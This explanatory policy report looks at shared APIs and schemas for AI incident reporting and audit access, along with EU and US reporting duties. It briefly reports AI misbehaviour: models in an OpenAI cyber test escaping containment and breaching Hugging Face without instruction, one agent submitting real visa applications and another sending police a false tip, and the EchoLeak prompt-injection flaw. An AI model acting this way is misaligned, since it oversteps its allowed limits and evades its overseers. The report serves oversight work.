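# Shared data interfaces for AI incident reporting and audit access

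## What a shared interface is and who holds the records

AI incident reporting means telling a public authority or the public when an AI system has caused or contributed to harm, or has broken the limits on its use. Audit access means letting an independent examiner study a system and its records. Both practices are new, and most of what outsiders know about AI failures still comes from the press. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) counts 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026 in three public databases, all of which depend on media coverage. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that such databases lack most of what an investigator would want: logs of the system's inputs and outputs, details of its version, and information about the other software it used.

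Some industries have gone further. Governments have required banks, for example, to open standard data connections to outside firms, known as open banking. The question is whether the same design could give regulators and independent auditors (together, overseers) access to AI incident records and to data on how AI systems behave in use, and where commercial secrecy makes AI different.

### APIs, schemas and interoperability

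An API (application programming interface) is a documented way for one organisation's software to request data or actions from another's. For example, a budgeting app needs to read a person's bank account to show how much she spends on rent, food and travel. She could give the app her password and let it copy what appears on the screen, but that would expose everything in the account. With an API, the bank publishes a list of requests its computers will answer, such as the current balance or all payments since 1 March, and the format of the answers. Once she gives permission, the app sends a request and the bank returns only the records requested. The bank keeps its own systems, and the app's maker does not need to know how they work.

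An app that reads data from forty banks will also misplace payments, without any error message, if one bank writes the day before the month and another writes the month first. The remedy is a schema, which is an agreed list of fields, formats and permitted values that every record follows. Agreeing on formats is easier than agreeing on what each field means. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the European Commission's reporting template for AI incidents has an "end date" field but does not define it. One company could enter the day it repaired the system and another the day the harm stopped, so a regulator could be comparing different things even though both entries were valid dates.

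Interoperability is the ability of separately built systems to exchange data and interpret it in the same way. The EU's Data Act, as quoted by the EU's railway agency (ERA), describes it as systems' ability "to exchange and use data in order to perform their functions". Neither definition requires the systems to work the same way internally, so organisations can keep their existing software and give authorised outsiders access to agreed data in a common form.

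X-Road, open-source software that connects the information systems of different organisations, is a working example of a shared interface. A central operator decides who may join and has each member's identity verified. Data then pass directly between the two organisations, and nobody else can read them. Each organisation decides which outside systems may use which of its services, so membership alone gives no right to anyone's data. Both sides keep their own time-stamped, digitally signed records of each exchange, which they can produce as evidence in court.

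The underlying records can stay with their owner. The US Food and Drug Administration uses its Sentinel network to study the safety of medical products. According to the Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works*, each participating health care organisation keeps its own data, runs an analysis on them and sends back results without patients' identities. A common data structure makes this possible, because a central team can write one query that every participant can run behind its own firewall.

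From here on, "shared interface" means a permanent API that gives authorised overseers access to records from many companies in one schema. Companies could send the records, or overseers could query them. Either way, the interface can carry only records that somebody has kept.

### The records an AI system leaves

Deployment telemetry is data that software records automatically while an AI system is in use: requests, outputs, errors, safety flags, and calls to tools such as a web browser or a database. Ezell and colleagues divide what an investigator needs into activity logs, system documentation, and tool information.

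A full activity log has to include the inputs and outputs of each component, with times and identifiers. The conversation on the screen is not enough, because an application usually adds its own instructions to the user's words before passing them to the model, and it may filter or reformat the answer. Some models also produce a reasoning trace, which is text in which they work towards an answer. These traces can help explain an error, although they do not always match the process that led to the output. System documentation describes how the developer (the organisation that builds the model) trained and tested the model, and includes a change log for each new version. Tool information covers what the system could access, what it tried to do there and what was returned.

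One organization seldom holds all of these records. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, sorted them by who usually has them. The host, the company whose computers run the model, can tell how many requests arrive and from which industries or regions. The application's developer knows what people use it for. Evidence of harm mostly comes from observing the people affected, which neither company is well placed to do.

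How widely the records are spread across organisations depends on the product. OpenAI develops and hosts the models behind ChatGPT and runs the application, so it holds almost everything about a ChatGPT conversation except what the user did afterwards. If an organisation downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters, and runs it on its own machines, the developer and the cloud companies may have no record of its use. Many commercial products fall between these two cases and involve several firms.

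### A wrong dose

Suppose a hospital uses an assistant that recommends drug doses. A software firm sells the assistant, which relies on a model from an AI developer, and a cloud provider runs the model. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work.

A doctor asks an AI assistant for a patient's dose of a blood thinner, at 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight. The patient weighs 154 pounds, or 70 kilograms. The assistant treats 154 as kilograms and recommends 154 milligrams instead of 70. A nurse gives the injection, and two days later the patient begins to bleed. If a pharmacist had caught the error in time, the event would have been a near miss, which is an event that could have become an incident but did not.

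Suppose the cloud provider has terms like those of Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, that runs models from many developers. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the customer chooses a setting for prompts and outputs. The strictest setting keeps nothing. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, require a setting that keeps the text for up to 30 days and lets AWS staff review it. No setting currently sends the text to the model's developer. The customer here is the software firm, so the hospital may not know which setting applies to its patients' data.

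| | Hospital | Software firm | Cloud provider | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | What the doctor entered, without the firm's added instructions | The full text, if the firm logs content | The full text for up to 30 days, or nothing | Nothing |
| Output | The dose on the screen | The model's answer and the dose displayed, if the firm logs content | The model's answer for up to 30 days, or nothing | Nothing |
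| Model version | At best, the version number of the assistant | The version it requested, if it logs this | The version that ran | What changed between versions, but not which one answered |
| Safety flags | Only those the firm passes on | Results of its own checks | Results of its misuse detection | At most an alert without the text |
| Patient outcome | The injection, the bleeding and the treatment | Only what the hospital tells it | Nothing | Nothing |

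The hospital knows that a patient bled after an overdose, but it cannot tell why the assistant produced the figure. There are at least three possible causes. The hospital's record system may have sent the weight without a unit. The software firm may have rewritten its instructions to the model and dropped the line saying that weights were in pounds. Or the developer may have issued a new version that treats a weight without a unit as kilograms, where the old one prompted for the unit. A different organisation holds the evidence for each cause, and the hospital may not know that anything changed because, as Allmendinger and colleagues note, AI providers can change their systems without notifying those who deploy them.

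Of the four, the software firm is best placed to link the records, provided it kept the right logs. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment (2026)* includes a compliance checklist for hiring software, and much of it would apply equally well to the dosing assistant. One item is whether the logs record each call to an outside model, along with the model's output and version, so that investigators can later reconstruct the model's part in an event. Another is whether the firm logs the content of the call or only metadata, such as its time. Metadata could show which version of the model answered the doctor, but not that the unit was missing.

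Safety flags would probably help little, because the automated checks that hosts run on traffic look mainly for misuse, and an ordinary question about a common drug does not resemble misuse. The first sign of trouble is the patient's bleeding. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. They conclude that no single organisation can see every indicator of harm, because these indicators are spread across developers, cloud providers and the applications built on them.

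Delay makes the gap worse. If the hospital's review committee takes up the case after six weeks, the cloud provider may already have deleted the only copy of the prompt held outside the software firm.

A different hosting arrangement would change who holds the records. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Google Cloud offers Claude models in two forms; Anthropic processes the customer's data in one and Google processes it in the other. If the software firm bought access directly from OpenAI, OpenAI would be both developer and host. By default, OpenAI keeps monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These may contain prompts, responses and the results of its automated classifiers. Approved customers can exclude their content from the logs, and a firm that handles patients' data would have good reason to apply.

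Developers have recently been working on ways to monitor use without holding the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system in August in which the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, automated software searches it for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic is stricter with its strongest models, requiring at least 30 days of retention by default, but its *Covered Models* also describes an option, due in phases from autumn 2026, for customers to keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Under such arrangements, an overseer who approached only the developers would find alerts without the underlying text. Any text that had been kept would be with thousands of customers.

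### Notice, continuing data and examination

"Access" can mean several things, and an overseer may want one without the others.

Notice is a report that a particular incident has happened. In the hospital case, it would state that a patient received 154 milligrams instead of 70, when this happened, and which product was involved. Laws in the EU and some American states already require notice of certain serious events. Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report include the exact model and system version, a description of the tools involved and a redacted activity log, while the company keeps the complete log in case investigators ask for it. How much a notice should contain depends on its purpose, and people disagree about what that purpose is. It could contain enough to establish the cause, or only enough for an overseer to decide which cases to examine more closely.

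Continuing data arrive on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Stein and colleagues list examples that governments could request: the volume of use by industry and region, what people use an application for, how far it relies on tools, and how many requests a company declined or accounts it closed. These figures supply a denominator for incident reports. Five notices of wrong doses imply a much higher error rate if the assistant made a thousand recommendations that month than if it made a million. Figures on use can also reveal that hundreds of hospitals depend on the same model, which no single notice would show. They may be commercially sensitive, since a breakdown by industry shows competitors where demand is.

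Examination is access to the system itself to test it. To find out which of the three possible causes led to the overdose, an investigator would want to rerun the doctor's request on the same model version with the same settings, once with the unit and once without. This is possible only if the developer or host has kept that version. Serious cases may also require access to the model's internal workings, which Ezell and colleagues suggest companies could provide on their own premises or through a purpose-built API.

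In 2025 security researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and the assistant would then disclose confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft repaired the flaw. Ezell and colleagues could work out from the public advisories that the software around the model had failed to filter the malicious input. They could not determine whether the repair was adequate, or whether the model had misidentified the instructions as the user's own or had identified them as foreign and followed them anyway. To answer these questions, they would have needed the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning traces and the change log of Microsoft's defences, which a company has reasons to guard.

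### Three positions

Supporters of a shared interface believe companies should give overseers a permanent connection to incident records and selected usage data, in one schema, so that overseers can combine data from different companies.

Others would have companies report incidents in confidence and admit investigators on site when a case warrants it, with no standing connection.

Opponents of both kinds of access argue that deployment data should stay secret and remain with the companies and customers whose trade secrets and private information it contains.

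## What must be reported today

EU and American state laws require companies to report only certain serious events, not every failure of an AI system, and the company makes the initial decision about whether an event qualifies. The EU AI Act calls these events serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a narrower term, critical safety incidents. The US federal government has no such law, but it has published voluntary guidance and told AI companies that they must report.

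| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Developer of a frontier model | Developer of a frontier model |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
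| Recipient | National market surveillance authority | The European Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour report | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Form | Commission template, first issued as a draft | Commission template | Date, short description, reason the event qualifies | Not yet in use |
| In force in December 2026 | Probably not in practice | Yes | Yes | From the start of 2027 |

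### The EU's two duties

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which the Act lists by use, such as ranking job applicants or sorting emergency calls. The provider (the EU's word for the developer) must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces product rules, in the country where it happened. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Their providers report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

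Both duties use the same definition of a serious incident. Sidhu and colleagues describe it as an event or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of the EU laws that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. The harm must have already happened. For example, if a system that sorts emergency calls ranks a heart attack as a minor complaint, the provider has ten days to report it if nobody notices and the caller dies, but doesn't have to report it if a dispatcher notices and sends an ambulance.

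The ten-day deadline runs from the moment of awareness, not from the death. The ambulance service will usually know before the provider, so the Act also requires deployers to tell the provider about serious incidents. A provider that has not yet found the cause can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

The hospital's dosing assistant would probably count as a medical device, as much medical software does under EU law. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so the patient's bleeding would be reported to the authorities under the older rules on device safety.

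Article 73 may not bind anyone yet. Its original start date was 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponed rules include the one that determines which systems are high-risk. On that timetable, Article 73 could be in force in December 2026 before any system counted as high-risk.

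The duty on providers of general-purpose models applies today, and it is the one that matters most to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), these providers must track serious incidents, document them, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures. The Commission can fine them up to 3% of their annual worldwide turnover.

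"Undue delay" is vague, but a code of practice that companies may sign to show their compliance sets specific deadlines. The version published in July 2025 gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission's template for these reports covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response.

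OpenAI signed the code in 2025. Hennis notes that signatories to the code recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which removes one reason to keep quiet about a doubtful case. The code also instructs signatories to consider near misses when they reassess their safety measures, although the Act never mentions near misses. A near miss can therefore lead a company to change its safety measures without having to notify the AI Office.

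Hennis was writing about a serious incident report that OpenAI had filed about a dormant German wiki its agents had taken over. The event did not obviously cause any of the harms in the definition. The Commission confirmed that it had the report but did not disclose when it had arrived or which article OpenAI had filed it under, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had a deadline or, if it did, whether it had met it.

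### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters) without authorisation, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
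- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The statute limits "catastrophic risk" to events involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A single patient's overdose would not qualify, even if the dosing assistant relied on a frontier model. The law also puts no duty on the hospital or the software firm, because neither trained the model.

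Deception is the only reporting trigger in California's law that does not require harm. Sidhu and colleagues point out that whether a developer must report some events before anyone is hurt therefore depends on this clause alone. The law is broader than the EU's in this respect, but narrower in nearly every other.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied its definition to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or to $1 billion in damage. The final version replaced this with California's definition. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the New York law and a similar one in Illinois, SB 315, take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both use essentially the same definition as California but shorten the deadline to 72 hours. From January 2027, a developer would have to report a critical safety incident to New York up to 12 days before its report to California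 was due, unless lives were at immediate risk.

### The federal guidance

In October 2026, three US federal agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The agencies were NIST (which sets technical standards), the NSA (the signals intelligence agency) and CISA (which defends civilian networks and infrastructure). The guidance uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence", or SI, for what most others call advanced AI. Its ten practices are voluntary. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents (AI systems that carry out actions by themselves) on long tasks with little supervision, but they may also apply to deployers.

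The central term is "SI control incident", which means that one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has imposed to limit the task or preserve human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The incident can happen in development, testing or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

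This definition separates failures that look alike from outside. The guidance would treat a data leak through EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, as an instructed action and not primarily as a control incident, because the assistant is following an attacker's hidden instructions. If the assistant had sent the same data to the same address on its own initiative, that would be a control incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the computer system is the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. A single event can be both kinds of incident.

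The agencies do not describe control incidents consistently. In its press release on the guidance, the NSA (2026) describes them as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". Under that wording, an agent that broke its limits inside a sealed test environment might not count, since nothing outside changed. An agent acting on an attacker's hidden instructions might count, since the user did not intend the result. Under the guidance itself, the first case counts and the second does not. Companies would follow the guidance, which is the fuller document, but people who classify incidents from the press release would build a different set of records.

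A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Hoefer reports that the guidance creates channels for companies to share information about both incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. This goes beyond the EU and state laws, which require no separate notice of a near miss. The guidance also recommends that companies coordinate with affected parties, share information publicly and set up a way for outsiders to report incidents to them.

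Each organisation is to set its own criteria and severity scores, so until there is a common scale, one company may rate an incident "severe" that another would rate "moderate". The agencies list incident severity scores among the areas for future work.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces Internal Report 8621, about a May workshop that brought together more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. The report covers cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, so its scope is wider than control incidents. It lists future work on evidence collection, information sharing, updates to NIST's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, and a clearer division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users. That division matters in situations like the hospital case, where four organisations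 could each assume that another would report.

### The White House demand

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. According to Hoefer, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form and went to the real one when the copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

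The next day the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, demanded that all AI companies immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said in a statement, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The statement did not define an incident or name penalties for failing to report one, and Curi and colleagues note that it is unclear how the demand would be enforced.

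"Immediately" also does not specify when the reporting period starts. Anthropic had disclosed a second case, in which a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. According to Hoefer, the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. Most of the delay came before detection, and a 72-hour deadline that starts when the company discovers the event would not have shortened that part.

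The task force has since adopted its charter, on 15 October, which opened a 120-day window to settle how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. That window closes in mid-February 2027. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and other problems. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

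On 12 November the task force discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays Reuters, describes possible approaches but no adopted rule or new legal protection. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says officials advised agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months in return for reports. The Reuters account is more reliable, since Emergent is a software vendor.

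The task force met six AI companies on 3 December to set deadlines under the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge from September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists dates for hiring an external auditor and for minimum internal controls, but none for incident reporting. For now, a company that wants to comply with the October demand has to work out for itself what to report and in what form.

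### Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards reduced so that the tests would show the full risk. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Hugging Face said, according to EconoTimes, that the intrusion reached its production infrastructure and accessed a limited set of internal datasets and service credentials, the keys programs use to identify themselves to one another. OpenAI disclosed the events publicly and allowed an outside investigation.

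Article 73 is the easiest to rule out, because the incident involved models under test, not a product in one of the listed high-risk uses. OpenAI did notify the AI Office under Article 55, but Fischer and Presta doubt that it had to. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and it is hard to call access to some datasets and credentials serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it is not binding. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable, but warns that future ones may not be.

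On the wording of the Act alone, the doubters seem to have the better case. In practice the answer was clearer for OpenAI, because the code it had signed sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. A company that had not signed could have argued that it had no duty to report to the AI Office.

Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation into the incident. If the event was a serious incident, OpenAI may have breached its reporting duty by disclosing too little. Otherwise, the AI Office would need to rely on other duties, such as the provider's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

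The answer is clearer under SB 53. The incident caused no death or bodily injury, which rules out the triggers for stolen weights and loss of control, and the damage was nowhere near catastrophic. The remaining trigger is deception. The models did get past their developer's controls, but reporting on this ground would have required OpenAI to find that they used deceptive techniques against it, that the test was not designed to elicit such behaviour, and that the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could contest each of these points. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the state definition. New York's law was not yet in force, and the same questions would have applied under it, with a shorter deadline.

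Under the federal guidance, by contrast, the event is clearly a control incident, because the agents took significant actions that nobody had told them to take and defeated the measures meant to contain them. A developer following the guidance would have notified Hugging Face and the government. But the agencies published the guidance three months after the event, and no company has to follow it.

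This disagreement could leave gaps in pooled incident records. If California's Office of Emergency Services collected only what SB 53 requires, it could have no entry for the most prominent AI safety incident of the summer, while the AI Office would have a report and an open investigation. A shared schema would not fill that gap unless the two authorities agreed on which incidents must be reported, or the interface accepted reports below the legal thresholds.

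### Forms, messages and queries

None of these regimes appears to accept machine-to-machine reports. The EU provides templates for a person to fill in. SB 53 requires little more than the date, a short plain description and the reasons the event qualifies. Some of the most important notices have been even simpler. Fischer and Presta recount that when one of OpenAI's agents breached a Medicare statistics portal, the company notified the Australian government by emailing a general public inbox.

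American cybersecurity reporting is somewhat more structured. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that CISA has added detail from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to its incident form. The catalogue partly standardizes reports, as a schema would, but companies still fill in a form. The rule that would make such reports mandatory for critical infrastructure under a 2022 law, CIRCIA, is waiting for White House review.

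Companies can already send cyber threat indicators, such as the internet address of an attacking server, to the government through an automated channel. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 directed the Department of Homeland Security to build it. The Act also lets companies share indicators with one another and gives them some protection from liability when they share with either companies or the government. An indicator is a small, standard item that rarely reveals much about the company that sends it, whereas a record of what an AI agent did over several hours is much longer and may contain customers' data. The Act is due to lapse on 11 December 2026.

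A regulator might receive reports by email and still have the power to query a company's systems, but California's law grants no such power. It does require the largest developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. This is the law's nearest equivalent to continuing data, but the summary contains only the company's conclusions, not the underlying records.

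Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives market surveillance authorities access to the documentation of high-risk systems and to the data used to train and test them, where appropriate through an API. Article 21 lets an authority obtain a system's automatically generated logs by making a reasoned request, if the provider controls them. Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a general-purpose model through an API to evaluate it.

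These powers let the authority examine a particular system when it has a reason, but they do not create a permanent connection. The provision on logs, which comes closest to deployment telemetry, belongs to the high-risk rules that the Commission proposed to postpone, while the provision that applies to general-purpose models is about testing the model. In the Hugging Face case, the AI Office can demand documents from OpenAI and ask to run its own tests on the model, but its access to records of what the agents did in July depends on what OpenAI has kept and hands over.

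## The case for a shared interface

Supporters of a shared interface point out that the records of an AI failure are scattered across organisations, so the failure can look like a one-off mistake to each of them. According to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform after release. Stanford HAI compares this with social media, where platforms had no duty to monitor or report harm, and policymakers were largely unaware of problems such as damage to mental health until these had become crises.

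Supporters can also point to the summer of 2026, when news that OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face prompted developers to look for similar incidents. They quickly found some at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). With a shared interface, an overseer could routinely run that kind of search across companies without waiting for one company to go public.

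### What the press misses

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much news reports leave out, using a rare case where a second source exists. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report any collision within ten days and the miles driven once a year. The researchers compared these reports with the self-driving car entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection that draws mainly on the press.

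Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database recorded at most four such incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month to the state. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 0 means they were unrelated and 1 means they rose and fell in step. The researchers also sorted each month into phases borrowed from epidemiology, such as "rare" and "rapid expansion", once using the press data and once using the official reports. The two classifications matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Shifting one series by up to six months did not produce a significant correlation either, so late press coverage was not the main reason for the mismatch.

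Some of this gap is harmless. A car scraping a bollard may belong in an official report but isn't news, so the weak correlation does not show that journalists missed serious crashes. The mileage figures are more important. Over the four years with mileage data, the number of incidents stayed roughly flat while the rate per million miles appeared to fall, though not by a statistically significant amount. Press data could not have revealed this because newspapers do not report mileage.

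Most AI products have no equivalent of mileage, which is used to calculate crash rates for vehicles. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence et al., 2025) lists this gap among the unsolved problems of incident reporting. Incident reports therefore need to be joined with data on use, which is the main argument for a shared interface.

But California collects all this through ordinary reports, so the study supports compulsory reporting and usage figures rather than an API in particular. Few companies run self-driving cars, and a clerk could combine their reports by hand. The argument for an API depends on scale. Matias and Zhang note that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and no office could match forms from that many sources by hand.

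### How far the proposals go

Stein and colleagues make the fullest case for joining data. They want governments to link information on which products use a model, how people use those products, and what harm follows. For example, many employers may screen job applications with products that rely on the same few models. A biased model could then turn away the same applicants everywhere, while each employer would see only its own rejections. But their recommendations are fairly modest. Governments would ask for specific figures, and companies could send regular streams of aggregated data, as payment firms do for the UK's Office for National Statistics. Companies could do this voluntarily at first, although the most cooperative ones would then be overrepresented in the data.

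Gailmard and colleagues propose adverse event reporting, the method drug regulators use to learn about harm from products already on sale. Core developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, and users and other companies could report voluntarily. A central office would receive the reports and pass them to agencies with expertise in the relevant field. The proposal would extend existing reporting systems where they are suitable. The overdose in the hospital example would go through the Food and Drug Administration's existing channels, with a flag for any other agency concerned. The regulator would rely on these reports and would not query anyone's systems.

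Abraham and colleagues ask for near-real-time reports, within 24 hours for the most severe incidents and 15 days for the mildest. California's SB 53 already contains both limits, so the larger change would be to what gets reported. Abraham and colleagues would extend Article 73 of the EU AI Act to all types of incidents and collect details about each system, including whether anyone had audited it before release.

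Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, come closest to proposing an API. They recommend standards that would let AI applications report incidents automatically, to supplement reports by people. They don't say how this would work, and none of these four papers describes a permanent connection that overseers could query. A shared interface would combine Stein and colleagues' joined data, Gailmard and colleagues' central intake, and Agarwal and Nene's automated reporting.

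### STIX and TAXII

Cybersecurity has a working model for this kind of exchange. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a schema for describing cyberattacks, and TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is a set of rules for moving those descriptions between computers. The standards body OASIS maintains both, and the US government's automated channel for threat indicators uses them.

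Suppose a bank finds that malicious software on its network is contacting a server at an internet address. The bank writes an "indicator" record with the address, a "malware" record that describes the software, and a "relationship" record that links the two. Each record has a type, a unique identifier, and the times when the bank created and last modified it. If an energy company later finds traffic to the same address, it can publish a "sighting" instead of describing the attack again. The sighting contains the identifier of the bank's indicator and the number of times the company saw the traffic. Anyone who receives both companies' records can tell that the same attacker may be active in two industries.

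STIX also lets the bank mark a record to tell recipients how widely they may share it. If the address turns out to be harmless, the bank corrects the mistake by reissuing the record under the same identifier, with a later modification time, and marking it as revoked. Only the bank can do this, so a third party cannot change what the bank reported.

A TAXII server keeps such records in collections, and each user's account determines which collections the user may read or add to. The energy company's software logs in over an encrypted connection and downloads everything added since its last login, which could have been five minutes earlier. It can upload its own records the same way.

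AI incidents are harder to describe than cyberattacks. An internet address means the same thing to every company, but companies may define "wrong dose" or "loss of control" differently. STIX does not solve this problem even for cybersecurity, because the standard incident record in version 2.1 contains little beyond a name and a description, and users have to add the rest as extensions. An AI interface could still borrow STIX's identifiers, links, markings and versions, though that would not ensure that companies used it.

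### An illustrative design

No regulator has adopted the illustrative design below, and its companies, identifiers and figures are invented. It uses the earlier example of the hospital's dosing assistant, which mistook pounds for kilograms.

Companies have to use the same names for the same things before anyone can match their records, so a public register gives a number to each version of each model and to each deployment (one company's product that uses a model). The model number has to identify the version that ran. Software firms sometimes request a model by a general name that points to the newest version, and the cloud provider's system decides which version that is. The provider would therefore have to return the exact model number with each answer, and the software firm would have to log it.

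Each incident also needs a number, which the interface assigns when the first report arrives. If the hospital and the software firm both report the overdose, they quote the same number, and the overseer counts it once. Sidhu and colleagues list a related question as unsolved, which is whether one fault that harms many people is one incident or many. In this design, each overdose has its own incident number, and a separate fault number groups those that turn out to have a common cause, so overseers can count both incidents and faults.

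The schema has a short core of required fields and a space for free text. Much of it could come from a template that Sidhu and colleagues drafted. In that template, the reporter marks each report as initial, follow-up or final, and each date or figure as known, estimated or unknown. Allowing "unknown" is useful because a company that has to fill in every field on the first day will guess.

Overseers can get data from companies in two ways. In the first, called push, a company's software sends each record to the overseer as soon as it is ready. This is fast, but the overseer accumulates a large store of sensitive data that attackers would want. In the second, the records stay with the companies and the overseer sends queries, as the Food and Drug Administration does through its Sentinel network. This leaves less data in one place, but each company has to keep a server running and the overseer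 has to trust the company's answers. The illustrative design uses push for incident reports, which are few and urgent, and queries for usage figures, which are bulky and needed only during investigations.

Overseers log in with a digital certificate, and their role determines what they can see. The medicines regulator can read complete reports from hospitals. The AI regulator can see which model was involved, how it failed and what harm resulted in every industry, but not the name of the hospital. An auditor can read only the records of the company it is examining. No overseer can see patients' names, because the record does not contain them.

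As in X-Road, both sides log every exchange. Each entry here records the account that made the request and the fields returned. The software firm can use this log to check whether the regulator has been looking at records unrelated to any investigation.

Corrections work as in STIX. When the software firm learns more, it sends a new version under the same incident number, and the earlier version stays in the system with its date. The interface notifies everyone who has read the earlier version. Without this notification, an auditor could keep citing a suspected cause that the firm ruled out weeks ago.

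### Two reports of one fault

Suppose a second software firm sells an app that calculates children's doses of a painkiller, at 10 milligrams per kilogram. It buys the same model from a different cloud provider. A child weighs 33 pounds, or 15 kilograms. The app treats 33 as kilograms and recommends 330 milligrams instead of 150, but a nurse notices and gives the right dose. The two firms send these records:

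| Field | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Incident number | INC-0417 | INC-0562 |
| Report type | Initial | Initial |
| Deployment | D-1180, hospital dosing assistant | D-2306, children's dosing app |
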